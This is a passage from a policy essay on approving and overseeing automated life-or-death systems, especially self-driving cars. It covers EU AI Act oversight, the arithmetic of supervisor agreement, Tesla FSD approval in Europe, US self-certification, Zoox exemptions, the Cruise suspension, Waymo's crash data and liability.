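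These duties cover most of what a supervisor needs, but the Act sets no minimum for how many errors a supervisor must catch. The trained doctors in Pakistan showed that awareness of automation bias is a weak substitute for such a minimum. The Act requires oversight in proportion to a system's risks, autonomy and setting, so a person needn't approve every action. For a response that must begin within a second, oversight could mean monitoring the results and switching the system off if they are bad.

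Article 14 doesn't yet apply. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that amendments published in July moved the start date for high-risk uses listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. That list includes systems that decide which emergency calls to answer first. The duties begin in August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

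### A separate test for removing the supervisor

A company that wants to remove the human will naturally point out how seldom the human disagreed with the machine. This is weak evidence. Let e be the share of decisions the machine gets wrong, a the chance that the supervisor accepts a right decision, and b the chance that the supervisor accepts a wrong one. The rate of agreement is then

(1 − e) × a + e × b.

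Suppose supervisors accept 98% of correct decisions. The table compares a machine that is wrong 1% of the time with one that is wrong 10% of the time.

| Supervisor | Agreement if the machine is wrong 1% of the time | Agreement if it is wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 90% of errors | 97.1% | 89.2% |
| Catches 20% of errors | 97.8% | 96.2% |

With the less attentive supervisor, a tenfold increase in errors lowers the agreement rate by less than two percentage points. The dangerous machine's agreement rate with that supervisor is almost as high as the safe machine's with a vigilant one. Agreement is therefore weak evidence of safety until someone has measured how often the supervisor notices a mistake.

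A test of whether the supervisor can be removed should therefore begin by planting known errors. Assessors can do this safely in a simulator or with recorded cases. They should keep the errors rare and the supervisor's workload as usual. Airport security services already insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to check whether screeners notice them.

The test should also count the harm that supervisors do. Suppose a machine handles 10,000 emergencies and gets 100 wrong. A supervisor who corrects 20 of those errors but wrongly overrules 50 good decisions raises the total number of errors to 130. If the supervisor corrects 80 errors instead, the total falls to 70. Keeping the supervisor is right only in the second case, even though the machine is the same in both.

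The most direct evidence comes from comparing people alone, people with the machine and the machine alone on the same cases. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) did this with 50 doctors. Doctors using a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* notes that the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. This suggests that supervision can lose much of the benefit of using a machine. But the cases were written summaries, so somebody had already examined the patient and decided which facts to include. A test of whether the doctor can be removed would have to include that work.

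Supervisors often do things that aren't in their job description. A bystander using a semi-automated defibrillator keeps other people clear of the patient, and a safety driver may notice a dirty sensor before the car sets off. Assessors should watch what supervisors do during ordinary operation and require the company to show who or what will do those tasks after full automation.

If the company logs every intervention and works out what would have happened without it, records from supervised use can help regulators decide whether to allow full automation. A takeover that prevented a crash should count as a failure of the machine, even though nobody was hurt. But a trial as small as Utah's opening phase won't be enough to decide this, because it would probably include none of the rare disasters that a supervisor is there to prevent.

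If the machine passes without a supervisor, the regulator can approve a limited period of unsupervised use and compare the outcomes with those under supervision. If it fails, the company may still ask to keep it in service with a person supervising. The regulator should agree only if the planted errors show that the person catches enough of the machine's mistakes for the two together to pass.

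## Who can give approval on society's behalf

Planting errors can show how many mistakes a machine and its supervisor let through, but not how many society should accept. Whoever approves a life-or-death machine has to know how often it will fail, decide whether that rate is acceptable, and have some right to decide for people who never asked for the machine. Of the bodies that could give approval, an expert agency usually knows most about failures, while an elected parliament has the best claim to speak for everyone.

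### Seven candidates

| Body | Can judge | Can't judge well | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert agency | Whether a design meets a standard | What the standard should be | It relies on the maker's data, and staff may move to and from the industry |
| Legislature | Which risks to allow and who is liable | Test results | Lobbying, or haste after a disaster |
| Ethics commission | Whether a rule is consistent and defensible | How often a machine will fail | The government picks the members |
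| Professional board | What good practice involves | Whether a machine should replace its members | Members protect their own work |
| Affected communities | Local dangers and burdens | Benefits to people elsewhere | The best-organised residents speak for the rest |
| Citizens' panel | What ordinary people accept after hearing evidence | Disputes between experts | The organisers choose the question and the experts |
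| Referendum | Whether a majority accepts a simple principle | Details, and fairness to minorities | Expensive or misleading campaigns |

The FAA's delegation to Boeing showed that an agency can lose its independence without anyone taking a bribe. European carmakers can choose which country's authority to apply to, and they pay for its work, so an authority known for refusing applications may lose business.

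Legislators are more independent of any one maker but have far too little time. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, issues about 50,000 type approvals a year, and no parliament could debate even the hundred most important. A professional board knows the work closely, but its members could lose that work to automation. Utah's medical board raised sound objections to the Doctronic pilot, but it was not a neutral judge of whether software should renew prescriptions.

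Communities can usually comment on these decisions but don't get to vote on them. In August 2023 California's Public Utilities Commission voted 3–1 to let Cruise and Waymo run paid driverless taxis throughout San Francisco at any hour. The city's fire chief had objected that the cars were getting in the way of fire crews, but the city had no veto. One commissioner who voted yes had been a lawyer at Cruise. Giving every city a veto would also be a problem, because the people who put up with a new machine may not be the people it saves.

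A citizens' panel is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lot, who question experts and make a recommendation. Ireland used one before it changed its abortion law. The panel's 99 members spent five weekends on the subject and recommended a much more liberal law, and in May 2018 about 66% of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. The referendum gave public consent after the panel had worked through the details. That combination could suit a question such as whether a weapon may choose human targets, but it would be much less suitable for a question about the failure rate of a braking system.

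Swiss voters can force a referendum on any new federal law by collecting 50,000 signatures. No campaign did so over the 2023 amendment that allowed automated driving, which took effect in March 2025. That may mean voters consented, or only that few of them noticed the change.

### One agency approves Tesla's system

On 10 April 2026 RDW approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers, brakes, changes lanes and turns at junctions by itself. The driver may let go of the wheel but must watch the road and be ready to take over at once. RDW emphasised that the car is not self-driving and that the driver remains responsible. *Mobiliteitsbeleid* (2026), a letter from the Dutch infrastructure minister to parliament, also distinguishes such assistance from vehicles that do all the driving without an active driver. The approval therefore shows how sign-off works but doesn't authorise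 full automation.

Tesla needed an exemption because its system broke the United Nations rules for driver assistance, known as Regulation 171. In Tesla's *Article 39*, a summary of its evidence, the company requests five departures from those rules:

- The car starts manoeuvres itself on motorways, without asking the driver to hold the wheel.
- It does the same on other roads, including city streets.
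- It can start a manoeuvre even if it has just warned the driver for inattention.
- It can corner harder than the rules allow.
- It can exceed the speed limit it has detected, to keep up with traffic.

Article 39 of the EU's type-approval law allows exemptions for new technology. The applicant must show that the technology is at least as safe as current rules require, according to the Finnish transport agency Traficom (2026).

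RDW had already felt some public pressure. ArenaEV's *Tesla's self-driving dreams hit regulatory potholes and licensing dead ends* reports that Tesla announced the agency had agreed to approve the system by February 2026. RDW denied this, saying it had agreed only on a schedule for Tesla to demonstrate safety.

When RDW approved the system in April, it said it had tested the system for more than 18 months on a track and on public roads. It claimed that strict driver monitoring made the system safer than other assistance systems, but it didn't publish the evidence. Six days later the road safety group ETSC sent RDW nine questions. *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) asks for public evidence that the system adds anything to the emergency braking and lane-keeping that EU law already requires. It also asks how the monitor treats a driver holding a phone, whether RDW tested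 the system at night, and how RDW assessed overreliance after weeks or months of use. American investigators had just linked overreliance on such systems to two fatal crashes.

The question about overreliance matters most, because Tesla's safety argument depends on an attentive driver and experiments show that people watch less carefully as a machine improves. Eighteen months of tests by professionals provide little evidence of how an owner will behave after commuting with the system for that long.

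### Parliament asks to see the evidence

In June Reuters reported that Tesla had given Dutch and Swedish regulators its own published safety statistics, including a claim that the system was up to ten times safer than human drivers. Ten of the 11 traffic-safety researchers Reuters consulted called the figures misleading marketing, according to DutchNews' *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*.

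On 16 June Habtamu de Hoop, an opposition member of the Dutch parliament, questioned the infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans (Tweede Kamer, *Vragenuur*, verbatim record). Karremans conceded that the statistics were open to question but said RDW hadn't based its decision on them. He refused to suspend the approval or to ask ETSC for its view. Asked for the test data, he said some of it might be commercially sensitive and he would see what he could share. He said he trusted RDW and didn't want to make the process political. De Hoop answered that road safety was exactly what parliament was supposed to check.

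Karremans was right that a minister shouldn't overrule test results, since one who could block a safe car could also approve a dangerous one. But he confused the question of whether the system passed, which engineers can answer, with the political question of whether a country wants hands-off driving on city streets based on that result. Members of parliament could hardly discuss the political question without seeing the test results.

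RDW then published a fuller account, *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. RDW staff had carried out more than 1,000 test runs over more than 3,000 hours, on tracks and public roads, in busy cities and in extreme weather. They had also compared data from 1.8 million kilometres that test cars had driven in Europe with the system on with data from recent Teslas without the system. RDW had checked how Tesla collected its data, and its own specialists had reviewed the company's statistics. For now, Tesla must report to RDW every month instead of once a year.

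This was independent work that went well beyond reading the maker's file. But the reply includes the amount of testing and not the results. RDW explained that commercial secrecy prevented it from giving full information in every case. It also changed its main claim. In April it had called the system safer than other assistance systems, and now it called it "at least as safe as" them. Neither version compares the system with a person driving without such help.

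RDW added that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands since April "without any relevant incidents", a term it didn't define. In 2013, human drivers in America covered nearly 150 million kilometres for each death. At that rate, ordinary cars would probably have had no deaths over 24 million kilometres either.

According to Tesla's own summary, cars using the system in North America had 40–69% fewer major collisions, depending on the type of road, than Teslas driven manually with active safety features switched on. Tesla warns that it couldn't control for traffic, weather, time of day or how difficult the driving was, so drivers may have used the system where driving was easier. In Europe, its engineers drove 793,000 miles without a collision that the company blamed on the system. By the formula for failure-free testing, that supports a rate below one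 in about 264,000 miles, which is far too weak to support any conclusion about deaths. Outsiders can read this summary but not the whole file that RDW judged. Tesla asked to keep the safety file sealed, according to Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*.

### From one country to 27

Other EU countries could adopt the Dutch approval without repeating the tests. ETSC (2026) reported that Belgium, Denmark, Estonia and Lithuania had done so by the end of June, even though the Danish motoring association said it had found a serious error in the system's behaviour. In a letter to transport ministers, *Tesla “FSD (Supervised)”* (2026), ETSC urged the remaining governments to wait until someone other than the manufacturer had publicly answered the group's main questions.

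Finland took longer and looked for what Dutch tests might have missed. Traficom thought well of the system overall, but it worried about slippery roads and about overtaking on winding two-way roads where hills block the view. It also noted that a driver whose hands are off the wheel must grab it before taking over, when it may already be turning. Finland has since recognised the approval too.

The Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles, in which officials represent their governments, decides for the whole EU. Approval needs votes from at least 15 of the 27 countries, together representing at least 65% of the EU's population. After two meetings without a vote, the European Commission moved the next meeting from 1 to 15 December, according to The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). France, long one of the main doubters, announced on 4 December that it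 would vote yes, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026).

Twelve countries, including the Netherlands, now allow the system, but most are small. Together they have a little under 30% of the EU's population, and France would bring that to about 44%, so the result of the committee vote still depends on other large countries. If the committee votes no, the national approvals would lapse after six months, according to Jakobi in *Tesla Assisted Driving*.

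The vote affects more than one company's cars. If the committee agrees to the exemption, Article 40 of the same law requires the Commission to start adapting the general rules to the new technology. Traficom expects this to take about two years, after which any manufacturer could use the technology. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026) argues that the two articles turn a technical vote into a major policy decision. The committee meets in private, and outside groups have no formal way to take part. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) calls it "an unelected committee meeting behind closed doors". ETSC had already complained to the Commission when it learned that the committee was about to vote on exemptions for earlier hands-free systems (ETSC, 2024).

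The committee's members answer to elected governments, and their power to refuse approval has changed the product, though ETSC's complaint about secrecy is fair. Under pressure from France, Germany and others, Tesla tightened its monitoring of drivers and dropped the name Full Self-Driving, which critics thought misleading. Drivers could previously set the car to exceed the speed limit by up to 50%, which Tesla cut to 10%. Jakobi adds that the setting now returns to zero each time the car starts, and that drivers must hold the wheel at speeds above 130 kilometres an hour. The Commission still expects further changes before approval. ETSC's *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) had asked governments in September to reject two speed functions altogether.

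De Hoop's questions led to a web page, while governments that could vote against approval got a slower car with a stricter monitor. It is also somewhat alarming that the first agency to approve the system had accepted the 50% setting, and that several countries adopted the agency's decision before Tesla changed the setting.

### Germany debates the principle first

Germany dealt with the ethics earlier and in public. In 2016 its transport minister appointed a commission on automated driving, led by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio. The 14 members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a Catholic bishop, a consumer advocate and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. Their report of June 2017 set out 20 rules. Under these rules, the state must license and monitor automated cars, and should allow them only if they are expected to do less harm than human drivers. If a car can't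 avoid hitting someone, its software must not choose between people by age, sex or other personal features. The members couldn't fully agree on whether a car may sacrifice one person to save several.

In 2021 the German parliament passed a law that allows driverless cars on approved routes or in approved areas. The law adopted the ban on weighing people by personal features. The federal vehicle authority permits the vehicle, and state authorities approve the area where it will run. A person must be available remotely to switch the car off or approve a manoeuvre, but needn't watch it constantly.

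German voters who disliked the rules could at least look them up, see which parties had supported them and vote accordingly. Dutch voters who dislike hands-off driving can't do this, because their parliament never voted on it. The order of events in Germany was less neat than it sounds, though, because parliament voted in March 2017, before the commission reported, to let drivers turn their attention from the road while certain cars drove themselves.

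The commission also had weaknesses. The minister had chosen all 14 members, two of whom worked for companies that would sell the cars. Its best-known rule concerns choosing between victims, which a car will rarely have to do. Everyday settings, such as how much room to leave a cyclist or how fast to pass a row of parked cars, will affect many more people. Neither the commission nor parliament set a figure for how much safer the cars must be, so the officials who test vehicles still have to decide that.

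### What people say they will accept

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer acceptable risk from people's behaviour. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, he compared the death rates of activities such as skiing, flying and using electricity with their monetary value to people. He concluded that people accept risks about 1,000 times greater when they choose them than when others impose them, and that acceptable risk rises roughly with the cube of the benefit.

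Starr's method counts any risk people put up with as one they accept, but they may not know about the risk or may have no alternative. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked people directly in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* Their 76 participants, from a branch of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, rated the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power, and said how safe each ought to be. They thought most of the existing risks were too high. They would tolerate more risk from things they found more beneficial, and their answers also depended on whether a risk was voluntary, familiar or dreaded. Seventy-six people from one local civic group can't represent a country, but their answers undermine the idea that present death rates show what the public has agreed to.

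Recent experiments have tested how safe self-driving cars must be for people to accept them. In 2019 Peng Liu and colleagues asked 499 people in China whether they would accept various rates of road deaths, some for self-driving cars and some for human drivers. To be equally acceptable, self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human drivers. About half the respondents hoped for a risk a hundred times lower than today's. In three studies in 2021, Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan asked a total of 4,566 participants how safe a self-driving car would have to be before they would use one. Many set extremely high standards, partly because they distrusted algorithms and partly because most thought they drove better than average.

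Polls on trust are even less favorable. The American Automobile Association reported in February 2025 that 13% of US drivers would trust a self-driving vehicle to carry them, up from 9% a year earlier, and about six in ten were afraid to ride in one.

Specialists have doubts too. EASA (2025) asked aviation professionals how far they accepted eight hypothetical uses of AI. Average acceptance was 4.4 out of 7, and about two-thirds of respondents rejected at least one use. They worried about the limits of AI's performance, about accountability and about losing their own skills, and a strong majority wanted firm supervision by regulators. Because of their jobs, they know more than passengers do but also have a personal stake in the answer.

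The wording of the question matters a great deal. "Would you ride in one?" is about a personal choice. Someone can refuse to ride in a driverless taxi and still think others should be free to, or can be happy to ride in one and want it kept away from schools. A regulator deciding what to permit has to ask people what should be permitted, preferably when they have just heard what harm waiting would cause.

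### Whether public caution costs lives

If people insist on machines several times safer than themselves, some will die while engineers work to meet that standard. Suppose that human drivers cause 1,000 deaths a year, that machines would cause 800 if they did all the driving today, and that the machines' yearly death toll would halve every three years whether or not anyone uses them. A public that demands machines five times as safe as people has to wait six years. Using the machines during those years would have saved about 3,400 lives.

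Consent and a fair distribution of risk matter as well as total harm, but they don't justify demanding near-perfection. If today's machine is 20% safer for pedestrians, cyclists and passengers alike, it treats no group unfairly and could go into use at once. Koopman's condition already rules out a machine that shifts much of the risk onto one group, and Starr's distinction between chosen and imposed risks supports extra protection for pedestrians rather than a higher standard for everyone.

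A better defence of public caution is that people distrust the safety figures, sometimes rightly. If a company says its car is ten times safer and most independent researchers call the claim misleading, asking for a large margin is a sensible way to allow for exaggeration. Someone who demands "five times safer" may only want to be sure that the machine is safer at all. In that case, a regulator can save lives by measuring safety independently, publishing the results, and then setting a lower threshold than the polls suggest. If the results are kept secret, people have no reason to accept a smaller margin.

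Some people would still prefer to wait after seeing trustworthy figures, perhaps because they find a death caused by software worse than one caused by a driver. A democracy may act on that preference, but surveys seldom mention the people who would die during the wait. A citizens' panel could tell its members about the 3,400 deaths, or whatever the real estimate was, before asking them to choose.

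### Dividing the decision

The decision can be divided so that each part goes to the people best placed to judge it, and none of the seven bodies has to make the whole decision.

| Question | Who decides | Who advises or checks |
|---|---|---|
| May a machine make this kind of decision, and who answers for it? | Legislature | Citizens' panel or ethics commission |
| How safe must it be, and for which groups? | Legislature, or ministers with its approval | People who bear the risk |
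| Does this design meet the threshold? | Expert agency | Outside specialists who can see the evidence |
| Where may it operate? | Regional or local authority, within national rules | Emergency services and residents |

Britain's 2024 Act follows this pattern for the threshold, and Germany's 2021 law follows it for the place of operation. The main danger is that a legislature passes a phrase such as "careful and competent" and the agency decides privately what it means. The agency should therefore publish its interpretation of the threshold before applying it to a particular machine, so that legislators can object before any decision depends on it.

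A legislature also needs to know when to get involved, because it can't examine 50,000 approvals a year. It could consider only requests to remove the person who confirms or supervises a life-or-death action, and requests for an exemption because existing rules don't permit what the machine does. The EU already has a procedure for exemptions, but it sends them to a committee of officials. It could instead let the committee judge the evidence and give the European Parliament a limited time, say three months, to object to the change in policy. Without a deadline, Parliament could block the change by delaying indefinitely, and no one would have to defend a refusal.

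Publication is hard to arrange because makers have legitimate secrets, and a company that expects its test failures to appear in the newspapers may run fewer tests. But an agency could publish what it tested, how often the system failed and why it accepted those failures, while keeping source code and designs confidential. Independent reviewers could read the rest under a duty of secrecy and state publicly whether they agree. Under this arrangement, Karremans could have answered De Hoop without revealing trade secrets.

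## Control after deployment: self-certification, monitoring, updates and withdrawal

An American company can put a driverless car on public roads without any federal body first deciding that it drives safely. The federal government instead relies on finding dangerous cars afterwards and having them repaired or removed, which is the main alternative to pre-approval. A regulator that approves machines in advance still needs much of this system, because software changes after approval and rare faults appear only in use.

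### Self-certification in the United States

Congress set up the American system in 1966. The road safety regulator, NHTSA, writes safety standards, and each maker certifies that its vehicles meet them. The agency buys and tests some cars. If it finds that a model fails to meet a standard or has a safety defect, it can order a recall, and the maker must fix the cars for free. A maker that discovers a defect itself must tell the agency within five working days.

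Federal standards cover matters such as stopping distance, but none covers when a self-driving car should brake. In a July decision on Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, NHTSA wrote that there are "no performance requirements" for an automated system that replaces a human driver, according to Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026). A company can therefore truthfully certify that its driverless car meets every federal standard without showing that the car can avoid a pedestrian.

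NHTSA can still treat bad driving as a defect, but only once it has evidence, and the process can be slow. In August 2021 it began investigating Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, after several crashes into parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen their driver monitoring. The recall came 28 months after the investigation began, well over the 1.6 years (about 19 months) that made deploying first the worse choice in the earlier worked example.

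In September 2016 the Department of Transportation considered asking for the power to approve automated vehicles before sale. In the same policy paper, it asked manufacturers for a safety assessment covering 15 areas, and a new one after any significant update. Electronic Design's *DOT Raises Specter of Autonomous Vehicle Tech Pre-Approval* (2016) credited pre-approval with some good in aviation and medicine, but argued that it had slowed innovation and kept start-ups out. The department itself worried about the resources pre-approval would require, since the FAA had spent about 200,000 staff hours certifying Boeing's 787. Congress never granted the power, and a new administration replaced the policy with lighter guidance in 2017.

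NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025) later proposed a voluntary scheme in which companies would accept reporting duties and outside assessment in return for exemptions from some vehicle standards. The agency withdrew the proposal in June 2026 because it expected few companies to join. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes the main carmakers' lobby saying that the reporting burden would probably outweigh the benefits for most applicants. The National Safety Council, a safety charity, had wanted the scheme to be compulsory. The outcome was predictable because companies that can already deploy without permission have little reason to volunteer for inspection.

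### Exemptions for cars without a steering wheel

Zoox needed permission because its robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals, and several federal standards assume that a car has them. In August 2025, after what Claims Journal (2025) describes as a lengthy back-and-forth, NHTSA let the company demonstrate its vehicles in public but not charge fares. In March 2026, the agency published Zoox's commercial application and gave the public a month to comment.

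On 30 July 2026 NHTSA exempted Zoox from parts of eight standards for two years. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* gives the limit as 2,500 vehicles a year, compared with a fleet of 105 at the time. The agency's review was narrow. It asked, for example, whether the vehicle could stop as quickly as one with a brake pedal, and the agency said it had no authority to make the exemption conditional on better performance from the driving software.

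The conditions attached to the exemption go much further than the review did. Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* lists the main ones:

- Trained staff must be available at all times to assist the vehicles remotely.
- The vehicles may not operate in adverse weather or carry children under eight without an adult.
- Zoox must disclose major software releases in advance and report monthly on events such as lane departures and traffic citations.
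- NHTSA can change, suspend or revoke the permission, and can order every vehicle to stop if it finds an imminent danger.

This is staged approval, since the agency can widen the permitted operations as the technology matures. But it applies to Zoox only because its vehicles lack manual controls. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, uses cars with steering wheels and pedals, so it needs no exemption. The Next Web's *Trump DOT proposes dropping the brake pedal requirement for fully autonomous vehicles* reports that Waymo provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week. The presence of controls that nobody uses is a poor reason to supervise the larger fleet less closely.

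Even the Zoox conditions may not last as a model. In June NHTSA proposed to drop the brake pedal requirement for cars that only a computer can drive, without changing the required stopping distances. It has proposed similar changes to the rules on wipers, defogging and gear displays. These changes are sensible, since a passenger could press a pedal by accident. But NHTSA expects that once they are complete, makers may no longer need exemptions, and the agency could then no longer use exemptions to impose conditions. Tesla is already expected to certify its two-seat Cybercab itself.

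Two planned federal measures could fill the gap. The government plans a permanent rule on incident reporting, according to *The On-Ramp* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Venable. NHTSA is funding a three-year, $5 million project to develop the first performance standards for automated driving, partly using data that Zoox must send. If the old rules end before the new standards arrive, companies will temporarily have no driving test to pass and no special conditions to obey.

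### How California stopped Cruise

American states decide who may operate vehicles on their roads, and some require a permit for automated vehicles. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and commercial deployment. A company that wants to carry paying passengers also needs permission from the Public Utilities Commission. In August 2023, the commission let Cruise expand across San Francisco over the fire chief's objections.

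On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but ran over her before stopping. Its software then misclassified the collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise staff met the department the next day. The department later said that they had shown it the video only up to the initial stop, and that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted that it had shown the whole video. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate found that staff had tried to play the full video to regulators, with poor internet connections in some meetings, but had not mentioned the dragging. The department received the complete video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits because the cars were unsafe and the company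 had misrepresented safety information.

The suspension came 22 days after the crash and 11 days after the regulator received the full recording. Two days after the suspension, Cruise halted its driverless cars across the country, and in November it recalled the software in 950 vehicles. It later admitted to filing a false report with federal investigators and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors, its owner, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

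Suspending a permit is quicker than forcing a recall because the burden of proof falls on the company instead of the regulator. NHTSA has to establish that a defect exists before it can force a recall, while California could take Cruise off the road at once and leave the company to show that it was fit to return. The suspension was also easier because Cruise owned the whole fleet.

Withdrawal therefore worked in the Cruise case, but the case is a weak argument for relying on withdrawal alone. The regulator depended on Cruise for evidence against the company, and learned the most important fact from someone else. The permit was also a form of pre-approval, and without it California would have had nothing to suspend. The federal government now wants a single national standard in place of what it calls a patchwork of state rules. If that takes away the states' power to suspend an operator, NHTSA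 will need an equally fast way to do so.

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. In September it published a comparison with human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. Waymo shows its confidence intervals as bars on graphs. The intervals in the table are approximations calculated from Waymo's crash counts, treating the human rate as exact.

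| Crashes involving | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag going off in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| An injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |

The figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault. The human baseline comes from police reports on passenger vehicles in the same counties and on the same kinds of road, excluding freeways. Waymo weights this baseline toward the districts where its cars drive most, since busy streets have more crashes. It also raises the baseline for injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of them are not reported to police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

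Waymo does its own analysis of how its crash rates compare with human benchmarks, using mileage it supplies. Its employees also developed much of the method, which was peer-reviewed in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). That paper covered 56.7 million miles and found 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions than the human benchmark, with a confidence interval of 87–99%. However, federal rules require Waymo to file the crash reports used in the analysis, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation.

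Insurance claims give a partial check, since they don't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo that covered 25.3 million miles. The study found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than for people driving recent models with modern safety features, so Waymo's advantage can't come mainly from having newer cars. The advantage has also lasted as the fleet has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an 80% reduction in injury crashes over the first 7.1 million miles, nearly the same as the latest figure.

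Deaths are still too rare to compare Waymo's safety with that of human drivers. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the human rate at about 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have had only three or four over the distance Waymo has driven. Waymo has almost covered the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock said a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it was as safe as human drivers. But its cars have been involved in fatal crashes, including one in January 2025 when a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, among them an empty Waymo. Counting that crash against the software would be harsh, but the 275 million figure applies only if there are no deaths at all, whoever is at fault.

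The comparison is also with all drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones, because Waymo has no mileage figures for careful drivers alone. The cities where it operates have little snow, and the baseline doesn't adjust for the time of day. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on streets the company has mapped in advance. These factors are unlikely to account for a 95% reduction, but they limit how far the result extends to winter roads or motorways.

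This is the best available evidence for deploying first. If a regulator had demanded statistical proof of safety before the first driverless ride, Waymo couldn't have gathered that proof, and there would have been roughly 840 more injury crashes. But the company had spent years testing with safety drivers, held state permits and expanded one city at a time. The record can't show that a well-designed review would have delayed Waymo, because it might have passed one easily.

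One company's safety record also doesn't show that another company's cars are safe. Uber and Cruise also put cars on the road without federal approval, and both gave up after their cars injured or killed someone. Cathy Chase, who leads an American road safety group, told Axios in August that there was "no evidence yet" that autonomous vehicles are safe, which is wrong about Waymo but fair about newcomers with a few hundred cars and different sensors. Waymo bases its claim to be "safe enough" on the judgement it makes in a safety case before each release, rather than on crash statistics, and no federal rule requires it to have a safety case.

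### Liability and insurance

In theory, a company that must pay for the harm it causes doesn't need a regulator to tell it to be careful. If a better sensor costs less than the injuries it would prevent, the company saves money by fitting it. Insurers strengthen this incentive by charging dangerous operators more or refusing to cover them until they improve.

The incentive weakens whenever the company expects to avoid paying damages. Suppose a precaution costs $4 million a year and would prevent one death a year, for which a court would award $10 million. If every family could prove its case, the company would take the precaution. If only three in ten could, the company would expect to pay $3 million a year in damages, so it would save $1 million a year by skipping the precaution and letting the deaths occur.

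Proving a case can be hard because the company usually holds the data. In August 2025 a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a 2019 crash that killed a young woman while Autopilot was engaged. Tesla had said it couldn't find data from the car, so the plaintiffs hired an expert to recover it. Few families could afford such an expert, and a verdict six years after a crash comes too late to influence the software involved.

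Compulsory insurance is meant to ensure that victims can be paid. California requires $5 million of cover from companies testing or deploying autonomous vehicles. The woman whom the Cruise car dragged reportedly settled for between $8 million and $12 million, so one serious injury could exhaust the required amount. General Motors could pay the difference, but a few such claims close together might bankrupt a small company.

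Like regulators, insurers have to judge a machine with little history. They usually blend an operator's own claims record with a broader average, and give that record more weight as the fleet drives more miles. But a record from Phoenix is a weak guide to the risk in Denver in winter. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* is about how to set premiums when a fleet moves into new conditions. If the insurer underestimates the risk, the premium gives the company no reason to slow its expansion.

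Approval can reduce a maker's liability. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court ruled that patients generally can't sue under state law over the design or labelling of a device that has received the FDA's premarket approval. Devices cleared through the easier 510(k) route don't have the same protection. Makers of automated external defibrillators therefore gained protection from such lawsuits when the FDA began requiring premarket approval for them. A carmaker that certifies its own product, by contrast, usually can't use compliance with federal standards as a defence. If the FDA overlooks a design fault in a device it approves, an injured patient may have no remedy. A legislature that introduces pre-approval for other machines should say explicitly that makers remain liable.

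### Incident reports and triggers for suspension

Neither approval nor liability catches every fault, so the machines also need monitoring in use. The simplest tool is a duty to report both incidents and the amount of use. Both figures are needed because a change in fleet size can push the number of crashes up or down even when the risk per mile moves the other way. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) reports that the count of autonomous vehicle incidents in its database rose slightly over time while the rate per mile driven in California fell, although either trend could have been due to chance.

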